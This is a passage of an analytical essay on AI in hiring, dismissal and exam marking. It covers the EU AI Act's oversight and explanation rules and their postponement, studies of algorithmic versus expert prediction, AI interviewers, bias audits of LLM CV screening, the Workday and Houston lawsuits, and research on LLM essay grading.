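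Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision was not based solely on the system's output, so a job applicant could use it if a recruiter had made the decision after looking at a ranking.

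*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for this right, calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. AlgoSoc is less hopeful, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the similar right in the GDPR, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The right's usefulness will also depend heavily on how much detail authorities demand. An employer might say that the software ranked an applicant 212th and that recruiters interviewed the top ten, which describes the system's role but gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

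### Whether a human must make the final hiring decision

The Act does not require a human to make the final decision to hire or reject someone, although many summaries tell employers that it does. Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible to override the system, and Article 26 requires the employer to appoint people who can do so, but neither requires anyone to examine every application.

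The Act sets stricter rules for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The police also may not rely "solely" on such a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. Neither rule covers hiring, dismissals or examinations. The European Commission's draft employment examples list software that automatically suspends tutors on a tutoring platform after three weeks of low ratings as high-risk rather than banned.

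A trained person who monitors a hiring system's results, examines a sample of rejections and can stop the software is overseeing it. One could argue that this oversight is worthless if nobody looks at each application. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent harm to fundamental rights and should match the level of risk, so a court might demand individual checks for an especially risky system.

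Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 applications and its software rejects 4,500 of them. Two trained employees read 100 of the rejected applications and look for signs of error. This could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules. Under the GDPR, however, software alone decided the other 4,400 rejections, so the retailer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

Now suppose that recruiters properly weigh all 5,000 applications and treat the software's score as one factor among several. The ban in Article 22 of the GDPR would probably no longer apply, but the retailer would still have all its duties under the AI Act. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not by itself affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose.

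The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and allows other laws to protect workers more strongly. Even if the tutoring platform's software met every condition in the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive would still require a human to decide on each suspension. The popular summary is therefore often right about what an employer in the EU has to do, but wrong about which law requires it.

### The delay until December 2027

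None of the high-risk duties for work and education applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July.

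The main reason was a lack of technical standards. Without them, developers have to work out how much is enough to meet a requirement such as "accuracy" and how to measure it. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard, a developer who follows it can presume that the product complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

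Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, but Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that a draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators agree to another delay.

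The EU's data-protection bodies had objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, concerned about postponing the central protections while AI was spreading so quickly. They asked legislators to keep any delay as short as possible. For another 16 months, the AI Act will not require an employer that uses dismissal software to appoint a trained overseer or tell anyone about it. The GDPR and national employment law provide only some of the missing protection.

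Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Under the amending regulation, a developer that has sold one copy by then can keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change. This gives developers a reason to release hiring and grading tools early. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but software for private employers has no such deadline. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because companies now replace the models in their products so often that few designs will stay unchanged for years.

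A court may have to decide whether the right to an explanation applies yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, and the delay covers a different part of the Act. A rejected applicant could therefore claim an explanation now. But the delayed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the employer could reply that no system legally has that status until December 2027.

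### Criticisms of regulating by risk

The Commission proposed this list of uses in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because a fixed list can fall out of date, legislators let the Commission add a use without new legislation if it belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. The entries are broad enough to cover much new technology. For example, a language model that marks essays "evaluates learning outcomes" just as older scoring programs did. Only new legislation can change the bans, but legislators added one in 2026.

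General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, and a chatbot's provider may not intend it for grading. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses a chatbot for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend takes on the duties of a provider. If teachers paste examination essays into a chatbot and adopt its marks, their school could have to write technical documentation for a system it cannot inspect. Few schools could do this, so many would probably forbid the practice or ignore the rule.

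Critics also object that providers classify their own systems. A company that sells hiring software saves money if it concludes that its product is exempt. Even if it accepts that the product is high-risk, it checks its own compliance, because the Act currently requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems on the high-risk list.

A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before selling the product, register the product in an EU database and show the reasons to the authorities on request. It cannot obtain the exemption merely by telling customers to keep a human involved. The 2026 regulation reduced the information that providers must register but kept the duty to register. These rules make false claims easier to discover if the authorities have enough staff to check.

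Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues more broadly that product-safety law, on which the Act builds, fails to address the unequal power of employers and workers. Product-safety rules work well when buyers want to protect the people at risk, as a hospital wants a scanner that does not injure patients. But an employer may want software because it makes people work faster. If the quota is unreasonable, accurate and well-documented software will still enforce it.

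This seems right, but it is more a reason to add to the Act than to abandon it. Yusifli recommends further rules specifically for workplaces. The Act allows governments to pass laws, and unions to negotiate agreements, that protect workers better than it does. In its draft guidelines, the Commission describes the Act's protection of workers as a minimum standard.

People who want a red line object more fundamentally that the Act treats rights as risks that benefits can outweigh. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider the use's likely benefits to individuals and society. On a risk-based view, a machine that wrongly dismisses fewer workers than managers do is an improvement, but Susienka's view is that even its correct dismissals can wrong people. If so, the harm occurs every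 time, and testing the software more carefully cannot make it less likely.

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that it need not trade one right against another. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research department. Assessors rate the effect on each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and serious the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair. They do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them, so small effects on other rights cannot hide a grave effect on equal treatment. But the method is advice for researchers seeking EU funding, not official guidance on the Act, and someone still has to decide which ratings are acceptable.

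The bans are a better reply because they show that a risk-based law can also set limits that no safeguard or benefit overrides. Legislators banned software that reads emotions from a worker's face, with narrow exceptions, but allowed software that ends a worker's contract if it meets certain conditions.

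## How well machines assess workers

If institutions owe people the better decision, it matters whether software judges workers better than managers and recruiters do. Psychologists were comparing formulas with experts' judgments decades before language models existed. Most of the evidence below concerns hiring, where many people apply for the same job and researchers can compare their outcomes.

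### Fixed formulas and expert impressions

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do. Grove and Meehl (1996) call them clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts about someone, perhaps with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. For example, an employer could add up each applicant's test score, interview rating and years of experience, and hire the people with the highest totals.

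*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies, the oldest from 1943, that had assessed workers or students both by expert judgment and by formula. The experts knew the jobs and organisations concerned, and with one possible exception the formulas used no information that the experts lacked.

The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and what later happened, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last two columns convert these correlations into how often each method would correctly pick the better of two people chosen at random, assuming predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

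| Outcome | Formula | Experts | Formula picks the better person | Experts pick the better person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| Students' average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

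Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference for job performance, 0.44 compared with 0.28, as an improvement of more than 50%. When choosing the better of two people, that means about six more correct choices in every hundred. This is useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but the formula still picks the wrong person about a third of the time. The formulas also lost their lead on two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for fitting their original data too closely, though the experts did not beat them on any outcome.

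In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, an earlier review of predictions about health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues similarly found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so experts often came close.

Experts seem to lose accuracy mostly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may count a gap in employment heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula built to imitate an expert's average judgements predicted better than the expert did, because it applied the same weights every time.

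But many of the numbers in these formulas came from people who had interviewed the applicants or watched them do exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. Their result also doesn't automatically apply to language models, because a model that rates a CV as a whole may have more in common with the expert than with the formula.

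*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct*, a later article for managers by Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (2014), recommends using an algorithm to narrow the field before people make the final decision. But people may not improve that last step. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that hires tended to leave sooner when managers made exceptions to test-based recommendations.

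### An experiment with AI interviewers

The largest recent experiment tested software at collecting information about applicants, the task that Kuncel and colleagues thought people did well. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 qualified for an interview. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

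The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Every applicant who completed the interview then took a standard test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tests machines as interviewers and provides little evidence of how well they would choose whom to hire.

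Of the applicants assigned to an AI interview, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer, a relative increase of 12%. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. These figures include applicants who received no offer, so much of the increase in starting and staying reflects the extra offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there after a month. This suggests that people who started were about equally likely to stay whether a human or the AI had interviewed them.

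Recruiters gave higher interview marks to people they had not interviewed themselves, mainly by giving fewer low marks, so they may have made more offers because they had become less strict. However, the new hires do not seem to have been worse. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version that the hires were no less productive, although Zhao and Wei (2026) note in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that performance records existed for only some of them. The transcripts suggest that the AI might help because its interviews covered topics more consistently than human interviews did and brought out more of the information that recruiters use.

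The recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% expected them to lead to more offers.

When applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI, 78% chose the AI. The voice agent telephoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some people may have stayed with the AI because it was already on the line. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Among those assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. In a survey completed by 14% of the applicants contacted, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human.

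The savings may be smaller than they look, since recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended, which is a reason to replicate it elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. A call centre that hires hundreds of people for nearly identical work is close to the most favourable setting for it.

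*Better Together* (2025) reports an even larger effect in another randomised experiment, with 36,862 applicants. AI-assisted interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. Recruiters read a report of each AI interview before deciding whom to put forward. But only about a quarter of the applicants invited to the 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it, and those who did were probably keener on the job. Their motivation, rather than information from the interview, may explain part of the higher pass rate.

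### Language models that screen CVs

Many employers use software to read applications before any interview. Researchers test language models on this task by giving them CVs that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race or gender.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs and asked whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved interviews for applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. A field experiment with human employers found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants. Most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and the rest showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured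 men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

Developers appear to have changed the bias, and in some cases removed it, by training the models further. A person disadvantaged by the new bias has the same complaint as a person disadvantaged by the old one, but this evidence is still hard to reconcile with the common belief that language models must reproduce the prejudices in their training data.

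The answer also depends on what the model has to do. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for the men, by 1% to 2.8%. Some of the wording also differed between versions, so the men's might describe a "technical lead" and the women's a "people manager". With that wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent. An employer could therefore find no bias against women in who gets an interview and still offer them less money if it relied on the same kind of software to set pay.

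Other results depend on details of the test:

- Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name in four models, including names associated with caste in India. But when they asked a model to compare two CVs, the order in which it read them significantly changed its choice.
- *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes six freely downloadable models that gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which a real CV may not include.
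- Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. The resulting gaps, of up to 12 percentage points, favoured Black and female candidates.

A model could treat every group alike and still choose badly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models chose the better of two CVs when one had everything the other had plus one to three further qualifications relevant to the job. With three extra qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better CV 99% of the time. With only one, Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 87% to 93% of pairs, GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, and an employer could pass those cases to a person. Larger and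 newer models generally did better in this test, and developers have since released stronger ones.

When two CVs were equally good, the models were supposed to say so, but most picked one in more than 10% of pairs, and some justified the choice with invented reasons, such as better formatting. Performance also fell somewhat on real CVs. Castleman and colleagues did not give the same pairs to recruiters, so their results don't show whether the models were better or worse than people.

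Experts did worse than formulas because they were inconsistent, and language models have the same problem. Unlike an equation that adds up test scores, they can give a different assessment when only the presentation of a CV changes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that among small models, those better at recognising qualifications were not necessarily more stable under such changes.

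### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over software that screens job applications began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human-resources software to many large employers. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also claimed that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

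In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue even though Workday was not the employer, on the theory that it might have acted as the employers' agent by taking part in their decisions. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to have later additions to the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The ruling did not decide whether the software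 discriminates, which Workday denies.

The audits can miss the kind of discrimination alleged in the claim about employment gaps. If both CVs in a pair have the same two-year gap, a model can treat the two names identically and still reject everyone whose gap was caused by serious illness. Finding this discrimination requires data on real applicants, which Workday and its customers have but outside researchers usually do not.

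Workday also says its tools advise employers and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", whereas the plaintiffs say a machine rejected them. As in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, much depends on how closely Workday's customers follow the software's recommendations.

### Why merit is hard to measure

The ideal way to test who judges workers better is to compare each judgement with the truth about the worker, but that truth is rarely available. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, "job performance" meant ratings by supervisors, so strictly speaking, the formulas were better at predicting what a supervisor would later think of someone.

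Employers can use a more objective measure, such as whether a new hire is still there after a month. Retention matters to call centres, where as many as 60% of workers may leave each year. But it measures how useful someone is to the firm more than how good they are at the job, since a poor worker may stay for lack of other offers and an excellent one may leave for a better job.

Castleman and colleagues built pairs in which one candidate had everything the other had and more, so the better candidate was clear. Real applicants seldom differ so neatly. If one has a degree and the other has five years' experience, recruiters can reasonably disagree about who is better, so there is no agreed answer to check the software against.

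The employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications and hires 100 people, of whom 80 do well. It knows that it made 20 mistakes in hiring, but not how many of the 900 people it rejected would have done well. If it trains software on its own staff, as pymetrics did with its customers' employees, the software learns to recognise people like those the firm already hires. The firm could learn more by hiring some people the software would reject, but it would have to pay them and accept that some would fail.

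Dismissals raise the same difficulty. Once a worker has gone, nobody can observe whether a second chance would have worked.

Bias in past ratings can also distort the test of the software. If managers rate women half a point lower than men for equally good work, software that predicts those ratings perfectly will do the same, and it will appear perfectly accurate in a study that treats the ratings as correct. More ratings of the same kind will not reveal the error. Someone has to judge the work independently, for instance without knowing who did it.

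Applicants in the Philippine experiment were assigned to the AI interviewer at random, so Jabarian and Henkel could compare the groups' outcomes without knowing anyone's true merit. But they could not tell which rejected applicants deserved a job, so they could not say how many people were treated unfairly in either kind of interview.

### The Houston teachers' scores

Even when the work is finished and someone can look at it, it can be hard to say what one worker contributed, as a dispute in Houston shows. The city's school district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores from software made by the company SAS. The software compared pupils' test results with what their earlier results suggested, and credited the teacher with the difference. If a class was expected to average 70 and averaged 74, the teacher was rated well. But a new tutor, a disruptive classmate or luck can also affect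 the results, and the statistics can only partly separate these from the effect of teaching.

Teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores. Their union and several teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal court allowed the central part of their case to go to trial. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so a teacher facing dismissal had no way to check whether the software had calculated the score correctly. The court reasoned that this could violate the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which protects many public employees in the United States. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores. The court did not find that the scores were wrong, and it accepted that a public employer may rationally use an imprecise measure.

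The case was settled that October. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify the scores.

Officials formally ended the contracts in Houston, so the machine did not make these decisions alone. But an official who could not check a score was no better able than the teacher to notice a mistake in it. The settlement required a score that people could verify. This is different from requiring a human to decide, and a supporter of Huq's well-calibrated machine could accept it. Verifying a score would not settle whether improvement in test results is a good measure of teaching.

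### Advice and decisions by machine alone

Nearly all the evidence in favour of machines concerns one part of a decision. The formulas combined scores that people had often helped to produce, and the AI interviewers collected information for recruiters, who then decided. In the audits, language models did give verdicts, but the CVs were invented or adapted and no job depended on the results.

Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment software, classifying them by what the software did and who made the final decision. None established that a machine can safely make the final hiring decision alone. The 40 works are a selection, so others may have established this, and the review did not cover appraisal or dismissal. Jabarian and Henkel mention one study that came closer, a 2020 field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill in which an algorithm could override human decisions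 about applicants. The applicants the algorithm selected accepted offers more often and were more productive once hired. Biased advice can also sway recruiters, so results for software that only makes recommendations may not show what recruiters using it will decide.

Prediction matters most in hiring. A machine's good record in hiring is little evidence that it can judge a dismissal for theft, which depends on what the worker did.

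## How well machines assess students

Researchers can give the same exam script to several people and several programs and compare the marks, which they cannot do with a worker's contribution to a firm. But the value of the comparison depends on how reliable the human marks are, and human markers often disagree about what mark a script deserves.

### How consistent human markers are

In 2025 students in England produced more than 17 million scripts for GCSEs, taken at about 16, and for AS and A levels, taken at about 17 and 18. The exam boards had around 73,000 contracts with examiners to mark them, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual. Usually one examiner marks an answer and nobody checks the mark.

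To monitor examiners, the boards slip in answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in twenty, and the examiner cannot tell which they are. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million comparisons of marks from the summer of 2017, mostly from these checks. It estimated how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95% of candidates would get the definitive grade or the one next to it.

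Grades on single papers are less reliable than grades for whole qualifications, because a generous examiner on one paper may offset a harsh one on another. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* gives Ofqual's earlier averages as just over 50% for English literature, about 85% for physics and about 95% for French.

These probabilities depend on the grade boundaries as well as on the examiners. If a B starts at 60, an examiner who is two marks too harsh changes the grade of a candidate who deserves 61, but not of one who deserves 65. Grades are therefore less reliable in subjects with boundaries close together, even when the marking is equally careful.

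HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* bases the claim in its title on the 2018 report. "Wrong" is probably too strong. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, while the boards' systems record only one. But this is unlikely to comfort a candidate who misses a university place because of which examiner marked the script. Sherwood complains that Ofqual has published these figures by subject only once.

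Data from challenged marks are more recent but less representative. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found an error in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they re-examined after the summer of 2025. Schools mostly challenge marks that look wrong, so the rate for all scripts is almost certainly much lower.

### How a program marks an essay

*Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, describes several marking methods that differ in how human judgement contributes to the mark.

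- *Fixed rules.* Examiners decide in advance that "oxygen" earns a mark, and whether "oxigen" or "O₂" does too. The program applies their decision.
- *Measured features.* Developers choose features that a computer can measure, such as length, range of vocabulary or number of errors. The program learns from essays that people have marked how to weight these features so as to predict a human mark.
- *Neural networks trained on marked essays.* The program finds its own features. Many of them mean nothing to a person, and even experts cannot follow how it combines them.
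- *Language models with a marking guide.* A general-purpose model receives the question, the guide and the student's answer, and returns a mark. It need not have seen a single marked answer to that question.

Feature-based scoring has been used for years, and automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, an English test. Exam boards have found it less useful because they rarely repeat questions, so they have no marked answers to train it on before the exam. A language model with a marking guide does not need this training, but it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, which the older systems did not do.

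Exams pose an extra difficulty because most English candidates still write them by hand. Williamson warns that a language model transcribing a script may silently correct apparent mistakes. A candidate who misspelt a word could then gain a mark for spelling it correctly.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often the program and the person give the same mark. Under this measure, a difference of one mark counts the same as a difference of twenty, so researchers mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for agreement by chance. An invented example with five essays, marked from 1 to 5, shows the difference.

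| | Human | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Essay 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Essay 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Essay 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Essay 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Exact agreement | | 60% | 80% |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Program A is off by one mark on two of the five essays, so its squared differences from the human's marks add up to 2, an average of 0.4 per essay. Shuffling its marks at random among the essays would give an average of 2.8, so its kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. Program B matches the human more often, but it gives the best essay the lowest mark, a squared difference of 16. Its average is 3.2, compared with 4 for shuffled marks, so its kappa is 1 − 3.2/4, or 0.20.

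A kappa of 1 means identical marks and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some studies report correlations instead, but *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) cautions that these can be high even when the marks are far apart. If a program gave every essay exactly ten marks fewer than a human did, the correlation would be perfect.

Program A's two mistakes both move an extreme mark towards the middle, so the weakest student gets a higher mark than they should and the strongest gets a lower one. This matters to students, but the program's high kappa doesn't show it.

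### Two large tests of current models

Early language models were poor at marking. In a 2023 study, a GPT model used with prompting alone reached a kappa of 0.39 on essays by learners of English. The two large tests below used far stronger models, and their conclusions were rather different. The table shows the best single model for each set of work.

| Work marked | Best model | Kappa with human marks | Kappa between two examiners |
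| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCSE English mock answers | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths mock answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE science mock answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Psychology assignments, Cambridge | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Psychology assignments, Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | Not measured |
| Psychology assignments, Manchester Metropolitan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | Not measured |

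In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on 32,534 answers by real students, each marked independently by two qualified examiners. They gave each model the mark scheme and a one-line instruction. In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other.

A program can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other if its marks contain less random error than theirs. Suppose two examiners' marks differ only because each makes random errors, and their kappa is 0.65. A marker who made no errors would reach a kappa of about 2 × 0.65/(1 + 0.65), or 0.79, with each of them. By this rough calculation, GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.75 in English is closer to an error-free marker's than to a second examiner's.

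These results call for caution because Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which supplied the answers from its mock exams and stands to gain from the result. The English figures rest on only eight questions and 899 answers. The researchers also picked the best of many models after seeing the results, though most models, including cheap ones, came close to the examiners or matched them. At list prices, marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120.

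The university results are less encouraging. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 761 pieces of psychology coursework and exam work that had counted towards students' degrees. All three bunched their marks around 60. When human markers had put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only about three apart. On average, the models' combined mark was 11.6 above the human mark for work people had marked below 50, and 11.9 below it for first-class work, which starts at 70. An essay that people marked at 74 could get 62 from the models, which is a degree class lower.

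Some of this bunching would appear with any second marker, because a very high mark is often partly luck and a second mark tends to be lower. But luck does not explain why the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human ones. Their spread was between 46% and 83% of the human spread, depending on the model and university.

Averaging the three models' marks hardly helped because the models made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. If a university used a second model to check the first, the second would often confirm a wrong mark.

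The kind of work probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. A GCSE mark scheme lists what earns each mark, at least in maths and science, while a university marker has to judge the quality of a long argument. Human marks are also less certain at university. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies in which the correlation between two markers of British psychology work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The models' best correlation with human marks at Cambridge was 0.67, which is within that range, but their best results at the other two universities were at or just below the bottom of it. Because each assignment had only one agreed mark, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from errors by the human markers.

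The choice of model also matters. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only one of four models, Llama 3.3, gave stable grades to school-leaving essays. Newer models are much better at most tasks, but a model that marks physics well may not mark German essays well.

### Language background, wording and tricks

A candidate's writing can reveal their gender, race or first language even when their name is hidden. Corsi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which machine scores varied with these traits. The differences were largest when the model could correctly infer the traits from the text. Someone writing in a second language may leave traces of this in every sentence, but they are not supposed to lose marks for it in a history or biology exam.

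Around 2012, researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, found the same problem in its older scoring program. The program gave test-takers from mainland China higher marks than human raters did, and African American test-takers lower marks. Fox and colleagues do not break down their GCSE results by group, so a program could achieve the high kappas they report and still be consistently harsh on a small minority.

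The wording of the instructions can change marks as well. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the instructions with each model. Gemini 3 Flash's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the versions, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle did not help. Giving them the university's full marking criteria improved none of them and made Gemini worse. People set the marking standard through those criteria, so this result weakens the claim that a program merely applies a standard set by people.

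Students will also learn what earns high marks from the program. In a study published in 2002, ETS invited experts to fool its scoring program, and one succeeded by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them 37 times. A language model would detect the repetition, but it may still reward polish more than a human marker would. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly linguistic ones such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks were reliably associated with five of these features, and the models' combined mark with 20.

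That does not prove that the models ignored the content, since students who understand a subject often write better about it. But it does suggest what advice would spread among students, which gives some support to Robbins's worry about machines changing our values. Students can also ask the same model to mark a draft again and again until the mark stops rising, which no human examiner would agree to do.

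### The 2020 A-level grades

A notorious case of machine grading involved no marking of students' work. When the pandemic closed English schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Schools instead sent in a predicted grade for each student in each subject, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then used a statistical model to adjust the grades, because it expected teachers to be generous. The teachers' predictions were generous, and would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

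For most classes, the model worked roughly as follows.

1. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 students had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier students.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

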